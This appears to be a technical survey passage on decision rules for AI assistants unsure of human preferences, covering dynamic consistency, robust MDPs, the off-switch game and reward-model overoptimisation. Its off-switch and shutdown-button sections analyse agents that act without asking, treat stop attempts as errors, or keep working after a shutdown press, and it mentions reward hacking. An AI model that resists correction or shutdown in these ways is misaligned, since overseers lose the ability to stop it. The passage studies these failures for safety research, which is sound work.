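A set of priors can be rectangular for one order of learning and not for another. Suppose each guest eats only meat, only fish or only vegetables. An assistant knows that between a third and a half of guests eat meat, and that the rest divide evenly between fish and vegetables. If it first learns whether a guest eats meat, its set is rectangular, because the other guests divide evenly under every prior. If it first learns whether the guest eats fish, the set is not rectangular. The share of fish eaters could be as high as a third, and the share of meat eaters among the rest could be as high as two thirds. Combining these figures leaves only two ninths of guests eating vegetables, but the assistant knows that as many guests eat vegetables as fish.

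The usual way of building a set of priors for preferences has the same problem. Designers choose several priors over the candidate preferences and combine each with the same assumptions about how the signals arise. According to *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, the resulting set is rectangular for an agent that learns the true preference first and the signal second. A real assistant learns in the opposite order. Using a result by Ellis, the paper shows that if every signal is possible under every preference, such a set can be rectangular for both orders only if it contains a single prior over the candidates.

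This helps explain how rectangular sets fit with an older result that seems to contradict them. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, keep all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle and add dynamic consistency. They show that the agent must then have beliefs that a single probability distribution can represent, and must update them by Bayes' rule. Adding dynamic consistency therefore rules out many of the choices, like those in Ellsberg's examples, that dropping the sure-thing principle was supposed to allow.

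Epstein and Schneider avoid this conclusion by fixing in advance what the agent will learn and when. They require consistency only along that path, so the agent can still have many priors. They also show that whatever ranges of beliefs designers choose for each next step, exactly one rectangular set fits them all. This suits an assistant that asks a fixed list of questions in a fixed order. An assistant that learns from whatever people say and do has no such list, and a set that is rectangular for one sequence of observations may lead it to break its plan under another.

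## Keeping a worst-case agent consistent

An assistant that learns from people rarely has a rectangular set of priors, so designers who want a worst-case rule usually have to modify the rule. In the car example, the agent plans to follow the signal, which guarantees an expected 3.75, but then buys the compromise, worth 3, whichever signal it sees. Some modifications make the agent keep its plan. Others make it anticipate its later choice and plan to buy the compromise from the start, which gives up the extra 0.75.

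### Binding the agent to its plan

The designers can work out the best plan before the agent starts and store a response to every possible observation. The agent then looks up its response instead of recalculating, which keeps the full 3.75. A stored table may be enough to make software follow the plan, whereas a person would need willpower or a contract.

The table grows quickly, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers and each set needs a response. It also has no response to an observation that nobody foresaw. More seriously, the table doesn't change how the agent evaluates its options. After o1, a worst-case agent that updates prior by prior still ranks the compromise above the fast car, so it has a reason to get around the table if it can.

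### Updating only some of the priors

The agent would have no reason to abandon its plan if its updated beliefs supported it. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) achieve this in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* by selecting which priors the agent updates. The agent first finds its best plan. After an observation, it applies Bayes' rule only to priors chosen so that the planned response is still a best worst-case choice.

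After o1, the fast car scores five times the lowest remaining credence in v1, and the compromise scores 3. The agent must therefore drop every updated credence below 0.6, which means every original credence below one third. After o2, it must drop every original credence above two thirds. If it drops only these, the planned car ties with the compromise, so the designers must also tell the agent to break ties in favour of the plan.

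The agent drops these priors because they would upset the plan, not because the evidence counts against them. If the compromise were worth only 2, an agent that doesn't randomise could keep updated credences as low as 0.4. Its beliefs about the buyer therefore depend partly on which cars are for sale.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that this dependence is unavoidable. In their main example, restated here as a lunch order for 120 employees, 40 eat only vegetables, between 30 and 50 eat only fish, and the rest eat only meat. As in the earlier lunch order, a worst-case assistant prefers vegetables to fish, but prefers fish if the caterer will add a meat dish either way.

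The assistant then learns that the guest doesn't eat meat. Prior-by-prior updating puts the chance that the guest eats vegetables between 4/9 and 4/7, so the assistant serves vegetables whether or not it ordered the meat dish. To keep both plans, it must use only chances of at least 1/2 if it didn't order the meat dish and only chances of at most 1/2 if it did.

A belief of 1/2 would satisfy both requirements. But suppose the caterer also offers a mixed plate that has a 19/36 chance of suiting any guest who doesn't eat meat. The best plans stay the same, but the assistant must now assign vegetables a probability of at least 19/36 if it has not ordered the meat dish and at most 17/36 if it has. Two assistants with the same evidence about the same guest must therefore hold incompatible beliefs because they placed different orders earlier.

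Hanany and Klibanoff's method also protects only the chosen plan. An agent that uses it may still change how it ranks the plans it rejected, though this usually does no harm. They show that no updating rule for worst-case agents can, in general, meet any of several stronger versions of the requirement.

### Remembering the branch not taken

Once o1 has arrived, the car agent can keep counting what its plan would have earned after o2. Gilboa and Schmeidler described updates of this kind in 1993, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism builds on the same idea. If the agent has plan π and observes o, it scores option a as

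min over P in C of Σᵥ P(v) [P(o | v) v(a) + Σ P(o′ | v) v(π(o′))],

where the inner sum covers every observation o′ that did not occur. After o1, the plan's response to o2 is still to buy the safe car, so the scores are as follows.

| Option after o1 | Expected worth under v1 | Expected worth under v2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (fast) | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 | 3.75 |
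| x2 (safe) | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 5 = 5 | 0 |
| x3 (compromise) | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25 | 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5 | 2.25 |

The agent buys the fast car, as planned. This works in general because each score is the guarantee of a whole plan, the plans differ only in their response to o1, and the agent has already found that no plan has a better guarantee than the one it chose. It also works for minimax regret, where keeping to the plan has a largest expected regret of 1.25 and switching to the compromise after o1 raises it to 2.75.

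The agent doesn't have to store the whole plan to do this. For each candidate preference, it needs only the probability of the evidence so far and the value the plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. After o1, these numbers are 0.75 and 0 for v1, and 0.25 and 3.75 for v2. After each further observation, the agent multiplies the first number by the probability of that observation and adds to the second what the plan would have earned otherwise.

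The agent needs both numbers. If it keeps the first and sets the second to zero, the fast car scores 0 after o1 and the compromise scores 0.75. An agent allowed to randomise then buys the safe car with probability 6/11, even though o1 is evidence that the buyer cares about speed. It does this because it is trying to raise the score under v2, and any purchase after o1 adds little to that score, since o1 is unlikely under v2.

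This update preserves bad plans as well as good ones. Suppose the agent starts with a plan to always buy the compromise. After o1, keeping to that plan scores 3. Switching to the fast car scores only 2.25, because under v2 the agent would get 0 after o1 and 3 after o2. Changing only one response never improves the plan, but changing both would raise the guarantee to 3.75. The designers therefore still have to search over whole plans at the start.

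An agent that keeps its plan by any of these three methods also keeps the plan's mistakes. In the trial with 1,100 patients, it would still choose the old treatment even after 99 of the 100 patients on the new one recovered. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs also applies, because what might have happened affects what the agent does now. For a buyer whose tastes were fixed before the signal arrived, these drawbacks seem worth accepting for an extra 0.75.

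### Enlarging the set of priors

Designers can instead replace the agent's set of priors with its rectangular hull, which adds every missing combination of predictions and updated beliefs. In the car example, the hull includes the belief that the signal is always wrong. Following the signal then guarantees nothing, so the agent plans from the start to buy the compromise. This makes the agent consistent but lowers its guarantee from 3.75 to 3.

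Bastianello and colleagues justify the hull as a way to revise a panel of experts. The new panel must keep the old panel's unanimous judgements about what to do after each observation and about plans whose results depend only on the observation. Subject to these conditions, it should include as many opinions as possible. Bastianello and colleagues prove that the hull is the panel that meets these requirements.

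The new members can contradict what everyone on the old panel knew. In the paper's main example, restated as a lunch order, 30 of 90 employees eat only vegetables, between 15 and 45 eat only fish, and the rest eat only meat. Fish and meat together suit exactly two thirds of the employees. But the hull includes a prior under which 15 employees eat meat and two thirds of the other 75 eat vegetables, which makes 50 vegetable eaters instead of 30. Fish and meat are then guaranteed to suit only 4/9 of the employees. Vegetables and meat are still guaranteed to suit 1/2, so the assistant now orders those.

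In the paper's pandemic example, a new virus may be deadly, a false alarm or an ordinary flu, and the government will learn only whether it is the flu. A lockdown will be popular if the virus is deadly, and staying open will be popular otherwise. Every expert puts the chance of a deadly virus at one third, so they all think staying open is more likely to be popular. But their estimates of the chance of flu range from 1/90 to 59/90. In the hull, the lowest chance of being popular is 4% for staying open and 12% for a lockdown. A government choosing between these two policies by the worst case would therefore lock down against the unanimous advice of its experts.

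The hull does less damage when the original set is narrow enough that the agent would have kept its plan anyway, as the car agent does when its credences in v1 range from 0.4 to 0.6.

Halpern and Leung give a similar condition for an agent that minimises weighted regret, but this agent must also keep options it can no longer choose in the comparison. They note that sets of priors often aren't rectangular in practice. They also criticise the usual models of rectangularity for assuming that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what it does, which makes it hard to describe someone who wants an apple less after eating five.

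### Foreseeing later choices

An agent can also keep its original priors and plan around its later choices, like the sophisticated agent that places no value on the signal. The economist Robert Strotz described such an agent in 1955, and Siniscalchi has developed the idea under the name "consistent planning". In the car example, this agent expects 3.

An agent that uses the rectangular hull also expects 3, but because it believes the signal might always be wrong. It therefore has no use for a device that would bind it to following the signal. The agent that plans around its later choices still believes that following the signal would guarantee 3.75, so it would give up as much as 0.75 for such a device.

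*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* turns planning backwards into a general rule. The agent needs a probability μ(o) for each observation and a set 𝒬ₒ of beliefs to use after it. It chooses the plan that maximises

Σₒ μ(o) [min over Q in 𝒬ₒ of Σᵥ Q(v) v(π(o))].

Each response appears in only one term, so the best plan chooses the response that the agent will prefer after seeing the observation. In the regret version, the agent minimises the average of the largest expected regrets, measuring regret against the options available after each observation.

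Three axioms characterise the first version. First, the agent maximises expected utility when it compares plans whose results depend only on the observation, and μ can be inferred from these comparisons. Second, when two plans differ only in their response to one observation, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on the responses they share. Third, after each observation, the agent satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. For regret, the paper adapts Stoye's axioms and adds similar conditions.

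The second axiom rules out the carried-over values that let the car agent keep its plan. It also rules out the lunch assistant's pair of choices. Hanany and Klibanoff show that any method of planning backwards must rule out that pair.

Designers can let the agent learn by using beliefs in 𝒬ₒ that don't come from Bayes' rule. For example, the agent can ignore any candidate preference that makes the evidence too unlikely. Suppose the car agent will see three independent signals and drops a candidate if a standard test rejects it at the 5% level. Under v2, the chance of three o1s is 1/64, or about 1.6%, so after three o1s the agent drops v2 and buys the fast car. If the signals disagree, it keeps both candidates and buys the compromise. Its expected worth is about 3.80 under either preference, compared with 3 for prior-by-prior updating and about 4.22 for a commitment to follow the majority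 of the signals. With a single signal, the test never rejects either candidate, so the expected worth is again 3.

This approach avoids the worst mistakes of the trial rule. The decision-maker builds a confidence interval around the estimated difference between the treatments and minimises the largest regret within it. Because the interval is symmetric, they choose the new treatment whenever its estimated effect is positive. They would therefore choose the treatment with 99 recoveries in 100. In the 18 subgroups of Saudi men where a conventional test favoured giving the information and the original rule withheld it, the new rule also favours giving it.

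The drawback is that the plan no longer has the best guarantee before the data arrive. The designers must also supply μ and the test level, and the rule does not ensure that these choices fit a coherent account of what the buyer wants.

### Tasks with many steps

Planning backwards is attractive partly because it makes long tasks manageable. The standard methods come from research on robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses part of the task from a set of possibilities. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits early results to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who studied uncertainty about where each action leads in 2005. They let the adversary choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, which makes the set of possibilities rectangular.

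Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this helps. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = max over π min over P of Σₐ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′ and γ is a discount factor below 1. A program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with a γ of 0.9, 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. Without a rectangular set, according to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), equations of this kind typically fail.

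Choosing the worst case separately at each step can make sense for uncertainty about the world, since ice on one road need not mean ice on another. It makes much less sense for preferences, because the same person is there at every step. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that if a program applies the step-by-step method to a non-rectangular set of reward functions, it finds the answer for that set's rectangular hull. The program therefore includes candidate preferences that nobody chose to add.

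Suppose a buyer wants two cars, and their values are added together. The first dealer sells only the fast car and a compromise car worth 2 under either preference. The second sells only the safe car and the same compromise. Buying the fast car and then the safe one is worth 5 in total, whether the buyer prefers speed or safety. But the step-by-step method allows the buyer to care only about safety at the first dealer and only about speed at the second, so it values that plan at 0. The agent therefore buys two compromise cars, worth 4 in total.

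When only the rewards are uncertain, designers don't need to accept this loss to keep the calculation manageable. As in Regan and Boutilier's method, a policy's value is the sum of its visitation frequencies f(s, a) multiplied by the rewards. For a finite list of reward functions r₁ to rₖ, Grand-Clément finds the best worst-case policy by maximising a number t subject to

t ≤ Σ f(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i from 1 to k,

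where f must be achievable by some policy. This is a linear program, and each candidate stays the same throughout the task. If the transition probabilities are uncertain as well, the shortcut no longer works, and Grand-Clément returns to rectangular sets.

The best policy can then depend on where the agent starts, so an agent that recalculates halfway may switch policies. After buying the fast car, an agent that considers only the second dealer buys the compromise, because the safe car could be worth 0. If the buyer prefers safety, the two cars are worth only 2 in total, less than two compromises would be worth. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has earned under each candidate, much as it can remember the branch not taken. It has earned 5 under v1 and nothing under v2, so the safe car would raise the lower total to 5, while the compromise would raise it only to 2.

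Letting the preference change at each step also removes any reason to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, but the agent doesn't know which. If it never sees its rewards, it can do no better than choose at random each time, which is worth 5 in total when γ is 0.9. If it sees them, it can try one action and then stay or switch, which is worth 9.5. But if the adversary can change which action earns 1 at every step, the agent can't use the first reward to predict the next one, and the guarantee is 5 again.

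This advantage depends on a precise list of candidates. Suppose the designers add every blend of the two reward functions, including one under which both actions always earn 0.5. No policy can earn more than 5 under that blend, so seeing the rewards no longer improves the guarantee. Averages of priors are different because an agent unsure which of two preferences a person has can still find out, while there is nothing more to learn from a person whose preference is itself a blend.

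### When the softened rule is consistent

The softened rule, which scores an option as −β log E[e^(−r/β)], needs none of these repairs if designers apply it to realised utility, meaning the value of what the buyer actually gets. Applied to a whole plan, it gives

S(π) = −β log Σₒ P(o) Σᵥ P(v | o) e^(−v(π(o))/β).

The inner sum equals e^(−Sₒ(π(o))/β), where Sₒ is the softened score the agent would calculate after seeing o. Each response again appears in only one term, and raising its score after the observation raises the whole plan's score. The agent therefore never has a reason to abandon its plan. This is expected because the rule amounts to averaging with −e^(−v/β) as the utility.

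Consistency depends on what the designers penalise, however. They might want the agent to be cautious about what the buyer wants while treating ordinary chance events in the usual way. The smooth ambiguity model that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005 makes this separation. In the car example, it first averages over the signals to get a plan's expected worth U(π, v) under each preference, and only then applies the penalty:

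K(π) = −β log Σᵥ P(v) e^(−U(π, v)/β).

Following the signal has an expected worth of 3.75 under both preferences, so there is no uncertainty to penalise and it scores 3.75 for any β. After o1, the only remaining uncertainty is about the preference, so the fast car gets the full penalty. The table assumes equal credences before the signal.

| β | Following the signal, judged in advance on realised utility | Following the signal, judged in advance with only preference uncertainty penalised | Fast car after o1, either version |
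|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 3.75 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 3.75 | 1.37 |

The compromise always scores 3. When β is below about 3.7, an agent that penalises only preference uncertainty plans to follow the signal but then buys the compromise, just as the original worst-case agent does. Hanany and Klibanoff list a later model by Klibanoff and colleagues among those in which the agent plans backwards. Planning backwards would make this agent consistent, but at a β of 2 it would again score only 3.

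Applying the penalty to realised utility avoids the reversal, but the agent then treats every kind of risk alike. With a β of 2, it would choose a guaranteed 3 over a three-in-four chance of a car worth 5, even if it knew exactly what the buyer wanted. It also can't make the lunch assistant's pair of choices, since it obeys the sure-thing principle.

In a task with several steps, realised utility must be the total over all the steps. If an agent with even credences and a β of 2 applies the rule to each dealer separately, the fast car and the safe car each score about 1.23, and it buys a compromise car from each dealer. If it applies the rule to the total, buying the fast car and then the safe one scores 5. It also keeps to that plan at the second dealer, provided it multiplies its credence in each candidate by e^(−w/β), where w is the utility it has already gained under that candidate.

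## Asking people and accepting correction under each rule

An agent that keeps to its plan may still act without asking anyone, or resist a person who tries to stop it. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal once switched off. Uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to let them decide, but how strong that reason is depends on the decision rule.

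### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person approve it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the action's worth to the person, with switching off worth 0. The robot wants the best result for the person but doesn't know U. The person does, and if they choose well they approve the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, so an averaging robot expects E[U] from acting, 0 from switching off and E[max(U, 0)] from deferring. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or below 0, deferring is never worse on average than either alternative. Its advantage over the better of them is

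Δ = min{P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting. Both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks U, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average. Alice would approve with probability 0.6, and the booking would then be worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so deferring is still better, but only slightly.

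The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a gamble between acting and switching off, and could not beat the better of the two. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

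To allow for mistakes, they use the usual model of human comparisons, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The person approves with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/k)), where a larger k means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting the value of the better alternative gives

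Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what overruling would cost if it happened at random. The first is the benefit of the person being more likely to approve better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Too much uncertainty can make the robot less useful, though. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

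### What each rule does when the person can err

Suppose an action is worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't. Switching off is worth 0, and the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten whatever the stakes. Let p be the agent's credence that people want the action.

| Option | People want it | People don't want it | Expected worth | Lowest worth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
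| Act | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Defer | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | −1 | 1 |

An averaging agent defers when p is 0.5, because deferring is worth 4, while acting without asking and switching itself off are each worth 0. It acts without asking when p is above 0.9 and switches itself off when p is below 0.1. More generally, if the person errs with probability e, the agent defers when p is between e and 1 − e.

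A worst-case agent switches itself off, because deferring could have an expected value of −1. Even if the person never erred, the agent would be indifferent between deferring and switching off, because it ignores the possible gain of 10 from deferring.

This caution depends on where the designers set the zero point, as the worst-case agent's choice of car did. If they assign 0 to acting rather than to switching off, under both preferences, then deferring is worth −1 or 9 and switching off is worth −10 or 10. Acting now has the best worst case, so the agent acts without asking.

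Restricting the set of priors also changes the result. Acting and deferring both become more valuable as p rises, so a worst-case agent judges them by the lowest credence in its set. If its credences run from 0.8 to 0.99, it defers, whereas an averaging agent with a credence of 0.95 would act. So a moderately cautious agent can be more willing to accept correction than an averaging one. The worst-case agent switches itself off only if its set includes credences below 0.1.

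A minimax regret agent defers whatever its credence, because deferring has a maximum regret of 1, while acting and switching off each have a maximum regret of 10. If the agent can't randomise, it would defer even to someone who is wrong eight times in ten, since the maximum regret would then be 8. If it can randomise, tossing a coin between acting and switching off has an expected regret of 5, so it defers only to people who are right more often than not.

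The choice also depends on how harmful an unwanted action would be. If the harm is L instead of 10, the largest regret is L for acting, 10 for switching off, and the larger of 1 and L/10 for deferring. An agent that minimises its largest regret without randomising therefore acts when L is below 1, defers when L is between 1 and 100, and switches itself off when L is above 100.

None of the rules gives the agent a reason to ask when every listed preference favours acting. If the action is worth 10 under one candidate and 2 under the other, letting a person who errs one time in ten decide reduces these to 9 and 1.8. All three agents therefore act, and if somebody tries to stop them for a reason missing from the list, they treat the attempt as a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe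 with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The example illustrates an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that uncertainty about preferences will not keep an AI under human control once it has learned all it expects to learn.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. The theorem states that free information never makes an averaging agent worse off in expectation. In the notation used for candidate preferences,

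Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σᵥ P(v | o) v(a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵥ P(v) v(a).

The left side is the utility the agent expects if it chooses after the observation, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses now. To prove the inequality, consider the option that is best now. That option's updated expected utility, averaged over the possible observations, equals its current expected utility. After each observation, the agent can still choose that option or switch to a better one, so waiting can't lower the average. In the car example with even credences, the two sides are 3.75 and 3.

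Information is free in this sense if getting it changes neither the options nor their utilities. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option.

The proof fails for a worst-case agent that updates prior by prior, because the agent may guard against a different prior after each observation. An option's worst-case value after the observation, averaged over the possible observations, can then be lower than its worst-case value now. This loss can outweigh the benefit of choosing after the observation, which is why the refund assistant would accept a loss to avoid seeing a customer's browser.

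Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, argue that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational but that using a set of priors is not. They therefore favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another does better under every prior in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows it. An assistant's designers could add an instruction to ask whenever the rule permits both asking and not asking. They could also use the kind of sets of priors that *Partially Identified Ambiguity* describes, for which better information is never worth less.

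Asking a person also does not commit an agent to following the answer. Suppose the agents in the table can ask the person and then choose for themselves. If the worst-case agent considers every credence from 0 to 1, it still considers them all after a yes, so it switches itself off and gains nothing by asking. After either answer, the regret agent again faces a largest regret of 10 from acting and 10 from switching off. If it can randomise, it tosses a coin and has an expected regret of 5. It achieves a regret of 1 only if it commits in advance to doing what the person decides. Regan and Boutilier avoid this difficulty by assuming that answers contain no errors, so each answer removes candidates from the list.

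### Why an averaging agent may not defer

Neth gives two reasons why the off-switch result is not a guarantee. The first is that the agent may not value learning. This could happen if designers give it a cautious rule, which they might do because many people are cautious. Even an averaging agent may be unsure that it will update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. If it assigns any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situations.

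The second reason is that people may send misleading signals. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's worth to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, and that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The value of deferring is then

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is below 40, the value of booking at once, if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants, so an error rate this high is quite possible.

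Good's theorem still holds in this example. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose, asking would never be worth less than booking. But with an ε of 2%, he would book whatever she said. Deferring is worth less than asking because he can't ignore her answer.

Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally given his prior, and that this may be fine if the prior is reasonable. But designers wanted uncertain robots because they can't specify the right utility function, and the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard to specify. A robot with a bad prior could fix the climate without asking and permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect, because it was confident that people would approve. Neth also argues that even rare failures to defer can matter, since a single one could do irreversible harm.

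The objection defeats the guarantee, but the 1.2% threshold depends on Alice being as likely to err about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one. If her mistakes instead follow the model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, Rob keeps deferring until her overall error rate reaches about 8%. Designers therefore need to know how people's error rate changes with the stakes, as well as the overall rate.

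Other sources of evidence can also remove the reason to defer. In the table, the agent stops asking when evidence raises its credence from 0.5 to 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. They find that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person.

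Uncertainty is still necessary for deferring to fallible people, though it isn't sufficient. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons before deciding whether to defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred. Robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. If communication itself reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

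The way designers collect preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. In their later paper with the refund example, Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose inconsistently. The robot interprets the inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer. Letting people answer that they can't choose avoids this, but deferring may then have a set of possible values instead of one. In the signalling paper, one test lets the robot defer only if the lowest of these values is at least as high as the value of acting or switching off, while another test uses the highest.

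### Adding a goal and a shutdown button to the worst-case rule

The low-impact proposal behind the car example includes a variant meant to make a worst-case system useful while letting people stop it. The designers give the system a main goal u, which might be wrong, and have it choose the plan π that maximises

εE[u(X) | O; π, u] + min over v of E[v(X) | O; π, v],

where X is the outcome, O is the information the designers supply and ε is a small positive number. The first term rewards progress on the main goal, and the second discourages harm under any listed preference.

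Shutting down scores 0 in the second term, so the system accepts an expected loss under some candidate only if that loss is no more than ε times the system's gain on u compared with shutting down. If that gain can't exceed B, the expected loss under any candidate is at most εB.

A press of the shutdown button is evidence against u. The first term averages over what would happen if u were correct. If people would rarely press the button under that assumption, cases with a press contribute little to the average. The system therefore has less reason to pursue u after a press and should behave more cautiously. This assumes that the designers have already told the system that a press is evidence against u, and that nothing in O makes that evidence irrelevant.

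But a system can behave more cautiously without shutting down. Suppose the main goal is to tidy a company's files, which is worth 20 if u is correct and −1 if v is correct, meaning people would rather keep the files as they are. People press the button one time in ten if u is correct and nine times in ten if v is. After tidying, the system can restore the old files, which adds 1 under v and subtracts 5 under u. With an ε of 0.1, its plans score as follows.

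| Plan | Worth under u | Worth under v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy, then shut down if people press the button | 20 | −1 | 1 |
| Tidy, then restore the files if people press the button | 19.5 | −0.1 | 1.85 |
| Tidy, then restore the files in every case | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |

The best plan is to keep working after somebody presses the button. The reasoning that supports a harmless-sounding action like restoring files would also support any other action that the system expects to raise the lowest score. The proposal's author considered this dangerous for that reason. A smaller ε tightens the limit on expected losses, but the limit is only as reliable as the system's calculations, and people may press the button because they no longer trust those calculations.

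### Separate rules for asking and stopping

Designers can also set when the agent asks separately from its rule for choosing actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do this for a worst-case agent that is uncertain about its environment, including which actions the environment rewards. The agent considers only its most probable models of the environment, up to a fixed share of its credence, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

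Because this makes the agent avoid anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor and a separate rule for when to consult them. At each step, the agent randomly draws a model of the environment and a model of the mentor, in proportion to its credences. It defers if the value of deferring under those models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the example with the fallible person, deferring is worth 9 if the drawn preference favours the action and −1 if it doesn't, compared with 0 for switching off. Ignoring the margin, an agent with even credences would therefore defer half the time.

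Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true models are among those the agent considers, the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it also probably never causes a given kind of event for the first time, even if the designers can't describe that event to it. But the probability that it consults the mentor falls to zero over time, so an agent whose users may change their minds also needs some other means of correction.

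An agent can also rank accepting correction strictly above its task, so that it considers the task only when its options are equally good in that respect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses such a ranking and proves that the agent defers in a single-step off-switch game even if it is certain about preferences. Benavoli and colleagues likewise propose that a shutdown instruction should take priority over any task, however valuable. Such an agent would obey the person in the table even with a credence of 0.99 that people want the action. This protects people when the agent's prior or list of candidates is wrong, but the agent also defers when the person is mistaken. *Core Safety Values* proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent can do either without the other.

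## Testing the rules in trained systems

So far, every agent has known exactly what each option is worth under each candidate preference, but a trained system has only estimates. Its candidate preferences are usually reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. When the system searches for high-scoring options, it also finds some whose scores are too high. Most of the experiments below concern uncertainty about the reward, but the main experiments on minimax regret take the reward as given and concern uncertainty about the environment.

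### Early tests with uncertain rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* tested worst-case planning on a simulated robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass. The designer wrote a reward function for maps without lava, so that choice was consistent with almost any value for lava. The robot sampled reward functions that fitted the designer's choice and planned its route for the worst of them. On new maps that were 5% lava, it entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written function literally. That was the main experiment's only baseline, so the result can't show whether averaging over the samples would have worked as well. According to the paper, such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

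The robot did better when it took the minimum separately at each step than when it took it over the whole route. This is surprising because the step-by-step method also guards against preferences that nobody has. The paper's explanation is that the robot had few samples, and the extra caution made up for this. To avoid a bad terrain, the step-by-step method needs only one sample in which that terrain is bad, while the whole-route method needs a single sample that gets every terrain right.

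Later work applied similar rules to language models. A model trained to score highly on a reward model tends to improve at first and then get worse by people's standards while its score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. To measure this cheaply, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels, varying only the random seed. They then scored each response by the ensemble's average, its lowest score, or its average minus a multiple of its variance.

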